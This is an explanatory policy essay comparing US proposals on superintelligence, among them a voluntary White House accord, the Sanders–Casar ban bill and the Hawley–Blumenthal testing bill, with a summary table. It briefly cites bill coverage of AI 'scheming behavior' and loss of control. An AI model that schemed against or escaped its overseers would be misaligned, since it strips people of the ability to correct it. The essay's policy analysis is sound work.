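The mildest option is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies can adopt these measures without waiting for Congress, and an external auditor might have noticed OpenAI's warning signs before July. But the accord is voluntary, has no legal force and doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

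Casar had said the week before that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some models and training, which weakens the claim, though each decided for itself when to stop and resume.

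Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a similarly voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The next day, one frontier developer published a plan to write recent state AI laws into federal law and then prevent states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would also strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation so that it could evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. Being able to measure self-improvement would help the government enforce a ban on it, though the plan doesn't propose one.

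Compulsory testing would go further. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as their code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The incidents the bill covers include loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Congress Docket's summary.

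The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and about five times what GPT-4 needed. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. This prevents an unelected official from changing the definition alone, but it could make the threshold slow to change. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the fine as at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million a year. That would ruin a small company, but it is only about 1% of the $30 billion at which investors valued Safe Superintelligence before it had a product. A well-funded developer might therefore pay the minimum fine and continue the violation.

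| Proposal | What it would do | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | None | Petition |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence permanently; pause training from 10²⁵ operations until a new department has rules | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
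| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and some research, possibly for decades | Sanctions, then stronger measures | Academic proposal |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Require government testing above 10²⁶ operations | At least $1 million a day | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
| White House accord | Commit companies to internal controls and outside audits | None | Signed, voluntary |

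A ban on systems that exceed human ability can't work unless somebody measures ability, so lawmakers don't have to choose between testing and a ban, though supporters of each often argue as if they did. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the job of testing to a department that already employs thousands of scientists and runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar would build a new department first and stop the industry while they built it. Testing could begin sooner and would interfere less with useful work, but it would leave companies free to keep approaching superintelligence until a test found something alarming in a system that already existed.
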